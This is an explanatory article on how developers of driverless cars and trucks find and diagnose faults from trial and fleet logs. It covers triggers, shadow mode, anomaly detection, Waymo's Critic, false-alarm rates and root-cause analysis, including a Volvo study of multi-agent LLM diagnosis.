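# Finding faults in autonomous systems from trial and fleet data, and the limits of that evidence

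## What does it mean to find faults from trial data?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless taxis, driverless freight and mining trucks, and AI software agents. Before releasing such a system widely, its developer usually puts it through trial operation, which means running it for a time in real conditions but under limits. For example, a person may sit ready to take over, or a few vehicles may be kept to a small area. Each vehicle logs what its sensors detected, how its software interpreted the data and how the vehicle then moved. The developer combines these logs into fleet data.

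Developers want to use trial data to find defects they can repair and to estimate how often the system will fail once the public depends on it. Repairing defects doesn't necessarily improve that estimate, and a company can find and fix a thousand of them and still have little idea how often its vehicles will fail.

Most of the evidence on how this works comes from driverless road vehicles, because much of their record is public. Operators in the United States must report even minor collisions to the federal road safety regulator, and some also publish their mileage. By its own count, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. About 92 million of those were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta. The total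 was a little over 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet was adding close to 4 million miles a week.

### Faults and failures

Suppose a driverless car's software ignores hand-held stop signs because its training data contained very few road workers holding them. This defect is a fault. From the day of release, it is present in every car that runs the software, even if none of them ever meets a road worker. A failure is an occasion on which the system behaves wrongly, such as when a car drives past a road worker's stop sign. The fault may cause forty failures in a month if the fleet passes forty such workers, but in a suburb with no roadworks it causes none and leaves no trace in the logs.

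These terms come from dependability engineering, where the usual reference is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues. It uses a third term, "error", for the wrong internal state that lies between the fault and the failure. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* presents the three as a chain in which a fault, when activated, causes an error, and the error causes a failure when it propagates. In the example, the sight of the road worker activates the fault, and the error is the car's internal picture of a road on which nothing requires it to stop. A failure follows only if the error affects how the car moves, and often it won't. If traffic has already stopped the car, for instance, the log will contain an error but no failure. A fault can therefore leave evidence in the log before it does any harm.

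What counts as a failure is partly a matter of choice. The textbook chapter *Software Reliability Theory* defines a failure as the moment when the user perceives that the program has stopped delivering the expected service. This definition fits pedestrians badly because they aren't users of the service. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) let the word cover a crash, a death, a near miss or a human takeover, depending on what the assessor wants to measure. Readers therefore need to know which of these events a failure rate counts before they can interpret it.

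### The stages of a trial

Companies widen a trial in steps, deploying first under narrow conditions and then relaxing them one after another. Koopman and Wagner (2016) listed this as a promising approach in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, and California has since made a version of it compulsory. The California Department of Motor Vehicles explains in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for a light vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy one.

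The safety driver must watch both the road and the automated system, and be able to take over at once. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* also requires tests under controlled conditions before the vehicle goes on a public road. When the system fails, the driver usually takes over, which protects everyone nearby but means nobody finds out what the car would have done next. Drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to faults. California used to require companies to report every takeover, but the count "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies now report only the takeovers that respond to a system malfunction.

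In the next stage, the driver's seat is empty, and the car carries either nobody or only the company's employees. The system must handle problems itself, usually by coming to a safe stop, and the log shows what happens after its mistakes when no driver intervenes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* argues that supervised miles cannot replace this stage, because human drivers may resolve awkward situations without noticing. The claim favors Waymo over rivals who build up from driver-assistance systems, but it is plausible, since a driver who slows early at a confusing junction prevents the event that an engineer would want to study.

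Then the public comes in, a few at a time. When Waymo opened in San Antonio in February 2026, it invited selected people who had downloaded its app, and declined to tell Axios how many were in the first group (*Waymo launches driverless car service in San Antonio*, 2026). Passengers now decide where the cars go, which the company had done until this point, and they ask for hospital entrances, stadium exits and badly lit car parks. On wider release anyone can hail a car, the service area grows, and the cars meet more rare situations because they make more trips. Waymo announced that San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa reached that stage on 14 October 2026.

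Waymo opened its service to the public much faster in San Diego than it had in Phoenix. In Phoenix, it took its first early riders in 2017 and offered driverless rides to the public in 2020 (Waymo, 2022). In San Diego, it was preparing in July to start driverless rides for employees (Waymo, 2026). The first public riders followed at the start of September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and the service was open to everybody by mid-October.

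A trial as short as San Diego's makes sense only if most of the evidence comes from somewhere else. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company compares its driving in each new city with a proven baseline and looks for local peculiarities. The trial is therefore mainly a search for differences, and it can find only those that appear while it lasts. Waymo picked Denver partly for its cold weather, and The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that months of testing with people in the driver's seat came first. The driverless stage began in July and public rides began at the start of September, so any snow in the record by then came from the earlier months with a person in the driver's seat.

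### Conditions, frequencies and scenarios

A system's operational design domain, as California's rules define it, is the set of conditions under which the system is "specifically designed to function", including weather, time of day and type of road. Its operational profile is a probability distribution over the situations that occur in real use. For a car in Denver, the design domain specifies whether the car is meant to drive in snow, and the profile describes how often it snows. Two cities can share a design domain but have very different profiles. For example, the same car may be approved to drive in rain and around cyclists in both cities, while one has ten times as much rain and ten times as many cyclists.

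The profile counts scenarios, which are traffic situations that unfold over time. Zhao and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail. A functional scenario is a plain description, such as "another car cuts in", and an abstract scenario puts that description in machine-readable form. A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 30 metres and a speed of 30 to 60 km/h. A concrete scenario fixes the values, for example at 12 metres and 45 km/h, so a tester can run it.

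With these pieces the failure probability has an exact definition. Take every concrete scenario $x$ in the design domain $D$. Let $I(x)$ be 1 if the car fails in that scenario and 0 if it does not, and let $p(x)$ be the scenario's frequency in use. The probability that the car fails in a randomly chosen scenario is

$$\theta = \int_{x \in D} I(x)\,p(x)\,dx.$$

Grouping the concrete scenarios into logical ones gives a more convenient formula, $\theta = \sum_i \theta_i\,p_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the chance of failure in group $i$ and $p_i$ is that group's share of real driving.

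### Two uses for the same miles

Debug testing is the search for faults to fix, so it succeeds when it produces failures. The tester can ignore the operational profile and choose conditions likely to cause trouble, such as low sun, a wet road, or a child behind a parked van. Acceptance testing estimates how often the system will fail in use, to decide whether to release it. A trustworthy estimate is a good result even if it shows a high failure rate. To get one, the tester must draw cases from the operational profile or know how to weight them by it.

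The formula shows why results from the first kind of testing do not carry over to the second. If engineers simulate 10,000 aggressive cut-ins and the car fails in 100 of them, those failures are very useful for debugging. For estimating risk, though, the test gives only $\theta_i$, which is one in a hundred, and not $p_i$. If such cut-ins make up one in 10,000 scenarios on real roads, they contribute one failure per million scenarios. If they make up one in 100, they contribute one failure per 10,000 scenarios, which is a hundred times as many, even though the test results are the same.

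Ordinary trial driving looks better suited to acceptance testing, since scenarios occur at roughly their natural frequency. Zhao and colleagues model it as random sampling from the profile. This holds only to the extent that the trial's mix of trips resembles real use, which is doubtful while the company still picks the routes. Waymo notes that the driving mix in its public service largely reflects what riders request, which is one good reason to treat data from later stages differently from data from earlier ones.

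The two uses also get in each other's way. Each time engineers fix a fault and update the fleet, the cars on the road are no longer quite the cars that drove the logged miles. Zhao and colleagues list software updates among the reasons why the usual assumption of a constant failure rate may not hold. (Even without updates, showing that serious failures are very rare takes an enormous mileage.)

### Adams's 5,000-year faults

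Finding and fixing many faults does not necessarily make a system much safer. The best-known evidence for this comes from E. N. Adams, an IBM researcher who worked out around 1980 how often individual faults in large IBM software systems caused failures. Zhao and colleagues report that over 60% of these faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure, on average, once in 5,000 years of operation. Such failures still appeared because many machines were running, and across 5,000 installations a given fault of this kind would cause a failure about once a year.

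Suppose one team removes sixty faults, each of which causes a failure on a given machine about once every 5,000 years. Together these caused 60/5,000 failures per machine per year, or about one every 83 years. Another team removes a single fault that caused a failure every five years, and prevents nearly seventeen times as many failures as the first team. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repair came from fixing a small number of high-rate faults, which turned up early in the software's life. Repairs could also introduce new faults, and Adams thought the typical user would do better to leave most faults found late alone until they caused trouble.

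That last piece of advice probably shouldn't be applied beyond mainframes. A mainframe failure lost somebody a day's work, but a fault that makes a car fail to detect a pedestrian is worth fixing even if it occurs once in 5,000 vehicle-years, which a large fleet accumulates quickly. There is also no reason to expect the figure of 60% to hold for software that learns from data. The enormous spread does seem likely to carry over. When some faults occur a thousand times as often as others, the number of faults fixed is a poor guide to how much safer the system has become, and no direct measure of how many remain.

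Deliberately testing hard cases may not be the quickest way to remove risk. Zhao and colleagues use a simple model with one fault, which causes failure in a fraction $q$ of the scenarios that arise in ordinary driving. The chance of missing the fault after $t$ such scenarios is $(1-q)^t$. If each deliberately chosen test has a chance $d$ of exposing the fault, the chance of missing it after $t$ tests is $(1-d)^t$. The chosen tests are therefore more likely to find the fault exactly when $d$ is larger than $q$. For example, if $q$ is one in 10,000, then 10,000 scenarios of ordinary driving miss the fault 37% of the time. The same number of chosen tests will almost never miss it if $d$ is one in 1,000, but will miss it 90% of the time if $d$ is one in 100,000.

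Spreading tests evenly across scenario types does not always help. With 100 types, each gets 1% of the tests. If the fault is confined to one type, that is ten times the share the type would get in ordinary driving if it makes up 0.1% of real miles, but only a twentieth if it makes up 20%. Which approach is better depends on where the fault is, and the testers do not know that when they choose.

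## How are possible failures picked out of fleet logs?

Fleet logs remove some of this guesswork because they come from cars that have already driven in real conditions, but engineers still have to find the few stretches worth studying. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record throughout a drive, and *SMc2f* (Chen and Greer, 2026) puts the output of a single car at terabytes per hour.

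The car's logged record of the road consists mainly of the object list, which gives the position, speed and heading of every road user the software has detected. The log also contains the software's predictions of where those road users would go next and the path it planned for the car.

People also create records of possible failures when a safety driver takes over, remote staff answer a call from a stuck car, or a passenger complains about a lurch. Each record points engineers to a moment in the log, so they don't have to search for it. But most of these records depend on somebody noticing a problem, and a passenger reading their phone won't report that the car didn't stop for a road worker's stop sign.

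Nearly everything in a fleet log is uneventful. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) describes common situations as "massively overrepresented" in driving data. The text logs of ordinary software are also lopsided. *TRAIL* (Hodaeian, Li and Chen, 2026) examined 50 million messages from 14 software systems and found that about a fifth of the message types occurred fewer than five times each. Those rare types made up less than 0.01% of all messages, but one of them recorded repeated login failures, a possible sign of an attack. All five programs tested for recovering a message's type were 15% to 52% less accurate on rare types than on common ones.

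Developers also have to decide when to select data. Reis and colleagues contrast recording everything and sorting it later with selecting data inside the car as they arrive. Selecting in the car saves a great deal of storage and transmission, but developers cannot later search the data that the car discarded.

### Triggers

A hand-written trigger takes a few signals from the car and returns yes or no. For example, a trigger can save the seconds of log around any moment when the car brakes harder than a set limit. Tesla had 221 hand-written triggers running on its fleet in 2021, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*, a summary of a talk by Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI.

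These rules take little compute, and an engineer can tell from the rule exactly why the car saved a clip. Their weakness is that they depend on a threshold. *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (2025) notes that in complex traffic a threshold can understate the risk when nothing crosses it, and overstate the risk when the driver has the car under proper control. For example, a car that ignores a hand-held stop sign drives on smoothly, so no braking trigger will fire.

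Developers can also train a trigger from examples. Karpathy (2025), in *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, a Tesla patent filed in 2019, describes a small classifier that detects something the driving network handles badly, such as a tunnel exit. A hundred or a thousand example images may be enough to train it. The classifier takes its input from an intermediate layer of the driving network, such as the second to last, and returns a score. The car uploads the image if the score passes a threshold, subject to limits such as one upload every 30 minutes. It also sends details such as its location, speed and steering angle.

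The driving network has already done most of the computation, so the classifier needs little more to run. Tesla can also send a new classifier to the fleet without changing the software that drives the cars. According to the patent, a classifier for cobblestone roads could start gathering pictures within minutes. A classifier is likely to miss things that the layer it reads doesn't clearly distinguish, because that layer's output is its only input.

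### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, software that might one day drive the car runs in the background while a person drives. It receives the live sensor data and records what it would have done. Engineers then look at the moments when this differs from what the driver did.

In a letter to the California DMV, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International in February 2018, Tesla said that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing features in this way and that it drew on billions of miles of their driving. During the same reporting year, it tested no cars in autonomous mode on California's public roads. By 2021, according to Dynamically Typed, Tesla had made the method a routine in which it ran a model silently, studied its predictions, adjusted the triggers, collected more examples of whatever the model got wrong, and retrained it. The company repeated this cycle seven times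 for one release and collected a million ten-second videos.

Shadow mode would probably expose the stop-sign fault, since the driver stops and the silent software would have kept going. Its advantage over triggers is that nobody needs to have thought of hand-held signs beforehand. Many disagreements are harmless, though, because people brake at different points and choose different gaps. Shadow mode also misses any mistake that the driver and the software both make, such as rolling slowly over a stop line. Because the silent software never controls the car, the log cannot show what would have happened if it had.

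A driverless car has no human driver to compare the software against. Developers can instead run new software over stored logs on a server, which *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) treats as an offline kind of shadow mode, and compare its choices with those of the version that drove the car. If both versions have the stop-sign fault, the comparison will not reveal it.

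### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector scores how far a stretch of log departs from normal driving. Developers train it only on ordinary driving, so they don't need examples of failures, which are scarce.

Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues built a detector that works on the object list (*Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings*, 2026). They hid parts of each road user's recorded track and trained a network to predict a compressed description of the missing parts. Standard anomaly detectors then used the network's internal representation of each track to pick out unusual tracks. The researchers knew of no public dataset with labelled anomalies of this kind, so they made artificial ones by altering the test data. The detector never intervenes in the driving, so engineers can examine the flagged tracks afterwards.

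A high score may also reflect something other than odd driving. In *Asleep at the Wheel*, Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026) trained a similar network on video from nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. They ranked clips by how badly the network predicted them, hoping that the clips worth reviewing would rank highest. They measured the ranking's quality by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and, for a random one, about the share of clips worth reviewing.

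In one test of a novelty score, all the routine clips came from nuScenes and most of the worthwhile ones came from two other datasets. The method scored 0.89, against 0.50 for chance. When Pavuluri and colleagues repeated the test using only nuScenes clips, the score fell to 0.29, against 0.24 for chance. The network had mostly learned to recognise which dataset a clip came from. A simple classifier trained on a few hundred labelled clips, using the same video features, scored 0.50, and six of its top ten clips were worthwhile, compared with three for the novelty score. These figures are rough because the nuScenes test had only 83 clips, 20 of them worthwhile. Still, a fleet that moves into a new city could easily have the same problem, with the detector flagging clips because of the city rather than the driving.

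Reis and colleagues point out that most detectors use a definition of "normal" that stays fixed after training until they are retrained. These detectors therefore find departures from past data, which is different from finding bad driving. Normal can also differ between vehicles. In *EngineAD*, Hojjati, Roth and colleagues (2026) tested nine anomaly detectors on engine data from 25 commercial vehicles and found that the results varied widely across the fleet.

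An anomaly detector that works from the object list would probably miss the road worker too, because a person standing still beside a road is an ordinary entry in that list.

### Searching by description

An engineer who knows what to look for can describe it in a sentence, such as "a truck cuts off a car, causing the car to brake abruptly". A search system then returns the matching logs, the seconds when the event happens and the road users involved. RefAV, the usual baseline, gives a large language model the sentence and 28 small functions, including one that tests whether a road user is turning. The model combines these functions into a short program that runs over the recorded tracks.

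Chen and Greer narrow the search in stages. First, a model that matches text to images compares the description with camera frames and keeps the five best three-second windows. A language model then writes the search program, guided by ten similar queries and their working programs, with up to five attempts to produce code that runs. Finally, a trained matcher compares each remaining track with the description and discards poor matches.

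They tested this on the validation part of Argoverse 2, a public dataset of 1,000 fifteen-second logs with 10,000 written queries. The main score, HOTA-Temporal, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a system finds and tracks the right road users while the description holds. Their system scored 53.12, and RefAV scored 40.17 when they ran it themselves. The image step alone accounted for 8.13 points of the gain, which suggests that leaving out images lowers RefAV's score considerably.

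Their system was also faster, taking 24.4 seconds to run one query on one log instead of 42.7, but that is still longer than the log itself. At that speed, one machine would need nearly eight years to run a single query over 10 million such logs, so a fleet operator would need many machines or a faster first step.

*AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition on the same dataset, in which the best team scored 38.50. The competition used different logs and a different scoring procedure, so this score cannot be compared directly with Chen and Greer's. The six leading teams had a balanced accuracy of 73% to 81% on the simpler question of whether a log contained the described event at all, compared with 50% for guessing. In their own system, Cao and colleagues repeatedly found programs that searched for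 the wrong type of road user, confused which vehicle was doing what to which, or set conditions so strict that nothing matched. Small differences in wording also matter, since "passing" may call for different search conditions from "overtaking".

The other common reason searches miss failures is that nobody thinks to look for them. "Road worker holding a stop sign" is an easy query to write, but only once someone suspects a problem with hand-held signs.

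In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Waymo combined rules with a multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, to find difficult driving situations for a public dataset. They sorted the logs into 11 categories. Nine covered particular situations: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, cut-ins, debris, special vehicles, manoeuvres on single-lane roads, and manoeuvres on multi-lane roads. The other two were a selected group called "spotlight" and a remainder. The rules used labels that software had already attached to the logs, covering detected objects, their tracks, their predicted movements and the map. For the spotlight group, the researchers used Google's Gemini model to search for unusual objects. The criteria included cyclists losing control, flooded roads and uniformed people directing traffic, so this search might well have found the road worker.

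In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of recent logs, the automated step kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of those, which left 0.03% of the original mileage. Difficult situations may be more common than that, because the 30% figure doesn't measure how many good examples the automated step discarded. A car may also have handled any of these difficult situations perfectly well.

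### The Waymo Critic

A learned critic is a model that takes a log and assesses how well the car drove. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes the company's version, called the Critic. Waymo trains large "teacher" models to analyse driving behaviour. These are too big to run over hundreds of millions of miles, so the company uses them to train smaller "student" models, which go through the logs and flag problematic or interesting driving. For each flagged event, Waymo generates a better alternative, trains the driving software on it, and tests the updated software in simulation, where the Critic checks the fix.

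In its later post on the lessons of 200 million miles, Waymo says that the Critic examines millions of road miles a week, as well as tens of billions of simulated miles. It checks safety, compliance with traffic law, how smoothly the car turns and how comfortable the braking feels. In principle it can flag a car that drives smoothly past a stop sign, provided that it recognises the sign. Neither post gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much the Critic misses.

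### Why most flags are false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms if the faults it looks for are rare enough. Suppose a fleet has recorded 10 million log segments, and 100 of them show a real fault. A filter flags 90% of the faulty segments (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others (its false alarm rate). It flags 90 faulty segments and about 10,000 sound ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flags is real, even though the filter classifies about 99.9% of all segments correctly.

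If a reviewer needs two minutes per segment, checking all the flagged segments takes 336 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Running a second filter on those segments can shorten this. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real faults and wrongly keeps 1% of the other segments. That leaves 81 real faults and 100 false alarms, which a reviewer can check in about six hours, but the process now misses 19 of the 100 faults instead of 10. The second filter cannot recover the ten that the first one missed, and a careless reviewer will miss a few more.

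The calculation assumes that the two filters make mistakes independently. If they were trained on similar data, the second will misclassify many of the same segments as the first. If the second filter accepted half of the false alarms, for example, 5,000 of them would reach the reviewer.

The result also depends heavily on the false alarm rate. The last two rows of the table show what the first filter would flag in the same 10 million segments if its false alarm rate were 1% or 5% instead of 0.1%.

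| Filter | Real faults flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example filter | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Example filter followed by a second | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Example filter with 1% false alarms | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Example filter with 5% false alarms | 90 | 500,000 | 0.02% |

Some false alarms are easy to remove. *LSRE* (2025) describes a classifier for dangerous situations that wrongly raised the alarm on 8.29% of frames in 30 minutes of normal simulated driving. A filter that smooths out brief fluctuations cut this to 0.98%. At that rate, 10 million segments would still give about 98,000 false alarms. The simulated drive contained no dangerous events, so this test could not show whether the filter also hides real ones.

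Waymo's reviewers kept a far larger share of what they saw, about 30%, because Xu and colleagues were looking for difficult situations, which are much more common than faults. Engineers looking for one particular rare fault should expect to discard nearly everything that passes a first filter. The remaining events are still only suspicious, and engineers have yet to trace each one to its cause.

### Can a filter find what nobody thought of?

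The main objection to these methods is that their designers' expectations or their training data limit what they can find. An engineer has to write the trigger or type the query, and an anomaly detector learns what is normal from past driving. Chen and Greer say that rule-based methods often fail to uncover new kinds of event. Learned models may have the same problem. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that a perception model set to follow lanes and the vehicle ahead under-reports hazards outside that task.

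Waymo builds its driving software, its simulator and the Critic from one foundation model. The company presents this as a strength, but it could also lead all three to share the same errors. If the model represents a road worker holding a stop sign in the same way as any other pedestrian, the car could drive past and the Critic could fail to flag it. The simulator may not reproduce the situation properly either, so testing there might not help.

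The Critic can catch some of the driving software's mistakes even though the two share a base model. In the experiment by Pavuluri and colleagues, the novelty score and the labelled classifier used exactly the same video features, but only the classifier did much better than chance, so the features held information that the novelty score failed to use. Karpathy's patent depends on the same kind of unused information, because its classifier finds tunnel exits from the internal signals of a network that has trouble with them. A critic also works from a finished log, which may show other drivers stopping or the road worker jumping back. But the Critic cannot catch mistakes where the shared model lost the relevant information at the start, unless something later in the log reveals them.

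Waymo replies that the Critic is meant to stop the driving software "grading its own homework", and that it is not the only check. The company also uses feedback from riders and local communities, several complementary evaluation methods and the judgement of human experts. It relies on its driverless miles to reveal new situations.

Complaints are probably the best part of this answer, because a resident who sees a car ignore a stop sign doesn't depend on Waymo's model to recognise it. But complaints cover only what people notice and bother to report. Using several methods helps to the extent that they miss different faults. In the worked example, two independent filters running side by side, each with 90% sensitivity, would together flag 99 of the 100 faults, but would also raise about 20,000 false alarms. If both missed the same faults, they would still flag only 90. Waymo has not said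 in either post how often the Critic and the driving software make the same mistake.

Measuring this from the logs is hard. People could review a random sample of the segments that the filter did not flag, but in the example those 9.99 million segments contain only ten faulty ones, so a reviewer would have to watch about a million to expect to find one. At two minutes each, that is roughly 17 years of full-time work. A quicker check is to plant known faults in the logs and count how many the filter flags, much as Fertig and colleagues did with their artificial anomalies. But the result applies only to the kinds of fault that people have already imagined.

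## How is a flagged event traced to a fault?

A flagged event shows engineers when something looked wrong, but not why. Suppose a reviewer confirms that a car drove past a road worker's stop sign. Dirt on a camera could have hidden the sign, the perception software could have failed to recognise it, or the planner could have failed to respond to a correctly detected sign. These faults need different repairs, even though the video looks the same in each case.

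Engineers trace a failure back to its fault through root-cause analysis. They establish when the problem began, build a timeline of what each part of the system was doing, and list possible explanations. They then test these against the log and the code, look for other events with the same cause, and try to reproduce the failure.

### Finding when the trouble began

The time on a report is often wrong. Volvo Autonomous Solutions runs driverless haul trucks at customer sites in Europe, and staff there often report a problem after the truck has stopped. The recorded time can be several minutes late, according to *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026). The system it describes therefore searches the logs for the last moment of normal operation and the first error, and concentrates on the period around them.

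An engineer who knows exactly when a crash happened may still not know when its cause arose. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from simulated crashes of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Approaching a junction, the car mispredicted the path of one vehicle and so decided to overtake another. By the time it predicted the first vehicle's path correctly, it was less than 14 metres from that vehicle and travelling at 39 km/h, which left about 1.3 seconds. It then correctly decided to give way, but still crashed. The wrong prediction appears in the timeline 3.5 seconds before the impact, so an engineer who looked only at the last second would find nothing wrong with the car's decision.

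No fixed length of recording solves this. Across 110 such crashes, the last four seconds before impact contained 72% of the moments that Sun and colleagues' safety rules marked as critical. Keeping the last 16 seconds captured 91% of them but discarded only 16% of the recording. A method that set the length separately for each crash kept 94% of the critical moments and discarded 62% of the recording.

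Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, encountered the same problem with robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou. They rebuilt cases in which a safety driver had taken over, and retrained a simulated driving policy on them. The policy hardly improved when training began at the moment of takeover, because the mistake had usually come earlier. They got better results by working back to the first moment when another road user did something that was rare in the policy's training data. The retrained policy passed just over 80% of the test cases, compared with 55% to 58% after training on plain replays of the logs.

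If no road user did anything unusual, the method classes the takeover as casual and discards it. This helps remove takeovers not caused by a fault, but it would also discard a takeover caused by the unrecognised stop sign, since the road worker only stood there.

### Testing rival explanations

Driving software often works as a chain. Perception detects nearby road users, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path, and control steers the car along it. An error early in the chain can make later parts behave oddly even when those parts have no fault.

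Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe a real Apollo bug that kept the car behind a nearly stationary vehicle even though there was room to overtake. A filter in the prediction module wrongly discarded likely paths, so the module predicted that the vehicle ahead would get in the way. The planner's behaviour looked overcautious but was reasonable given that prediction. The prediction module has more than 29,000 lines of code, so engineers who trace a fault to it still have a lot of code to search.

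Sun and colleagues check the car's prediction first, then its plan, then how it followed the plan. If the planned path was clear of the paths the car expected other vehicles to take, but not of the paths they actually took, the prediction was wrong. If the prediction was right, they examine the plan. If the plan was also sound, they compare it with the path the car took, since a difference suggests that the car skidded.

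To test the method, researchers planted known faults in Apollo and collected 1,206 crashes. It identified the right kind of cause in 96% of the crashes from prediction faults and 86% of those from planning faults. Many of the misses involved several connected causes. For example, a fault that made the car overtake too readily also made it drive faster, and it then skidded on wet or snowy roads.

The method can only check what the software records. When Sun and colleagues applied it to Autoware, another open-source driving system, it could not identify two of the five kinds of cause because Autoware's messages lacked the necessary fields. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering would probably provide even less data to check.

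Zheng and colleagues use language models to propose explanations and test each against the log. The models classify an abnormality as the source of the failure, a knock-on effect, a reaction to another problem or a coincidence. They then compare what each piece of code does with what the design documents require of it. For seven of nine real bugs, the system ranked the faulty class (a unit of code) among its top five candidates. In all the test cases, the failure came within five seconds of the behaviour that triggered it, so the result does not cover faults that take longer to cause a failure.

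An investigator can also go wrong by settling on a theory too early. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses of cloud-computing failures with six open-source language models that newer models have since surpassed. When a model fixed on one theory, or failed to revise one that the evidence contradicted, it was at least 45% less likely to find the right cause. Hard cases may explain some of this difference, because they can lead to both the fixation and the wrong answer.

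The strongest check on an explanation is to reproduce the failure, because an explanation can fit the log and still be wrong. Zheng and colleagues accepted a case into their test set only if the car failed with the faulty code and passed with the reference version. They ran each case at least three times because the same scenario can turn out differently between runs.

### The Volvo haul-truck study

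Volvo's engineers often cannot rerun an incident when they start investigating it. They have a short ticket, sometimes with the reporter's guess at the cause, and several gigabytes of recordings from the truck. Seegers and colleagues built a system of AI agents that uses only this material to produce a ranked list of possible explanations, each with the code that may be at fault.

The system first separates what the reporter observed from what the reporter suspected. Only one agent sees the suspicion, and it must look for evidence against it as well as for it. The other agents receive a neutral description, the state of every subsystem before and during the failure, and a timeline of important events. Each uses a different method:

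- One builds a fault tree, which works down from the symptom through the combinations of conditions that could produce it.
- One keeps asking why each effect occurred, and compares where the problem appeared with where it could have appeared but did not.
- One follows messages and function calls through the code.
- One searches recent code changes for a regression, a fault that an update introduces into behaviour that worked before, as with Waymo's cars and school buses.

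A separate model then rates the explanations, and the ranking favours those that several agents reached independently.

Seegers and colleagues tested the system on 12 solved incidents that they had chosen for variety and had not used to tune it. For each one, they supplied the code as it stood just before the fix and withheld everything later. They compared the system with a single agent using the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, and the same tools. Both produced three ranked explanations, which the researchers checked against the code that engineers had changed to fix the fault.

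| Result over 12 incidents | Several agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right module in the top three explanations | 11 | 9 |
| Right file in the top three explanations | 10 | 8 |
| Right function in the top three explanations | 6 | 4 |
| Right file in the first explanation | 8 | 6 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

A lead of two incidents out of 12 is weak evidence, and Seegers and colleagues say it may reflect variation between runs. The larger system located the code more precisely in four incidents and less precisely in two. For the price of one run of the larger system, a company could run the single agent nine times and compare the answers. Testing the larger system against those nine runs would be fairer.

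One incident shows why it can help to hide the reporter's theory. A truck under a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp, which stood for a forbidden drop, and in some repeat runs it drove onto the edge. The software searched for dangerous terrain only below a certain speed. When the truck briefly exceeded its limit, the search switched off and the software did not detect the edge. The reporter had seen the truck exceed the limit and blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's explanations followed that theory. In the larger system, the only agent to find the real fault had never seen the theory, and its explanation ranked third because the ranking rewards agreement.

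The reporter's theory can also help. In another incident, only the agent that examined the reporter's theory produced an explanation that both of the study's human experts gave full marks.

The timeline was useful even when the explanations were wrong. In eight incidents, both experts judged that it at least narrowed the search to the right area, including two in which neither accepted any explanation. But the system builds the timeline mainly from departures from expected behaviour, so it can leave out a cause that produces none, such as a message that never arrived.

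### What the experts' disagreement means for the data

The two experts were engineers from the team that develops the trucks' driving software. They rated the top three explanations for each incident on a five-point scale, using the actual fix as a reference. An explanation counted as correct if it scored at least 4, meaning it identified the same defect and would have led an engineer to the right place. One expert accepted an explanation in nine of the 12 incidents, and the other in only four. Their agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than expected by chance.

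The two experts differed mainly in strictness, since the one who accepted only four of the system's explanations accepted none that the other rejected. Comparing the explanations with the code changes does not show which expert was right. In three incidents, the system named a file or module that the fix had changed, but neither expert accepted its account of what went wrong. In another, the explanation named none of the changed code because the fix was spread over 17 files, yet both experts accepted it.

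A company that stores diagnosed causes in a database is storing judgements like these. Volvo's system would have had a success rate of 75% with one expert and 33% with the other, and neither figure alone would have shown that the experts disagreed. A claim that a certain share of failures comes from perception may be unreliable for the same reason. The experts also knew the fix, so people labelling incidents during a live investigation would probably agree even less.

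Diagnosed causes can still be useful as data. If one person labels everything to the same standard, a change over time may reflect a real change in the causes, whereas pooling labels from several teams can create differences that exist only in the labelling. Broad labels are also more reliable than narrow ones. When an explanation only had to name the right subsystem, both experts were satisfied in eight incidents instead of four.

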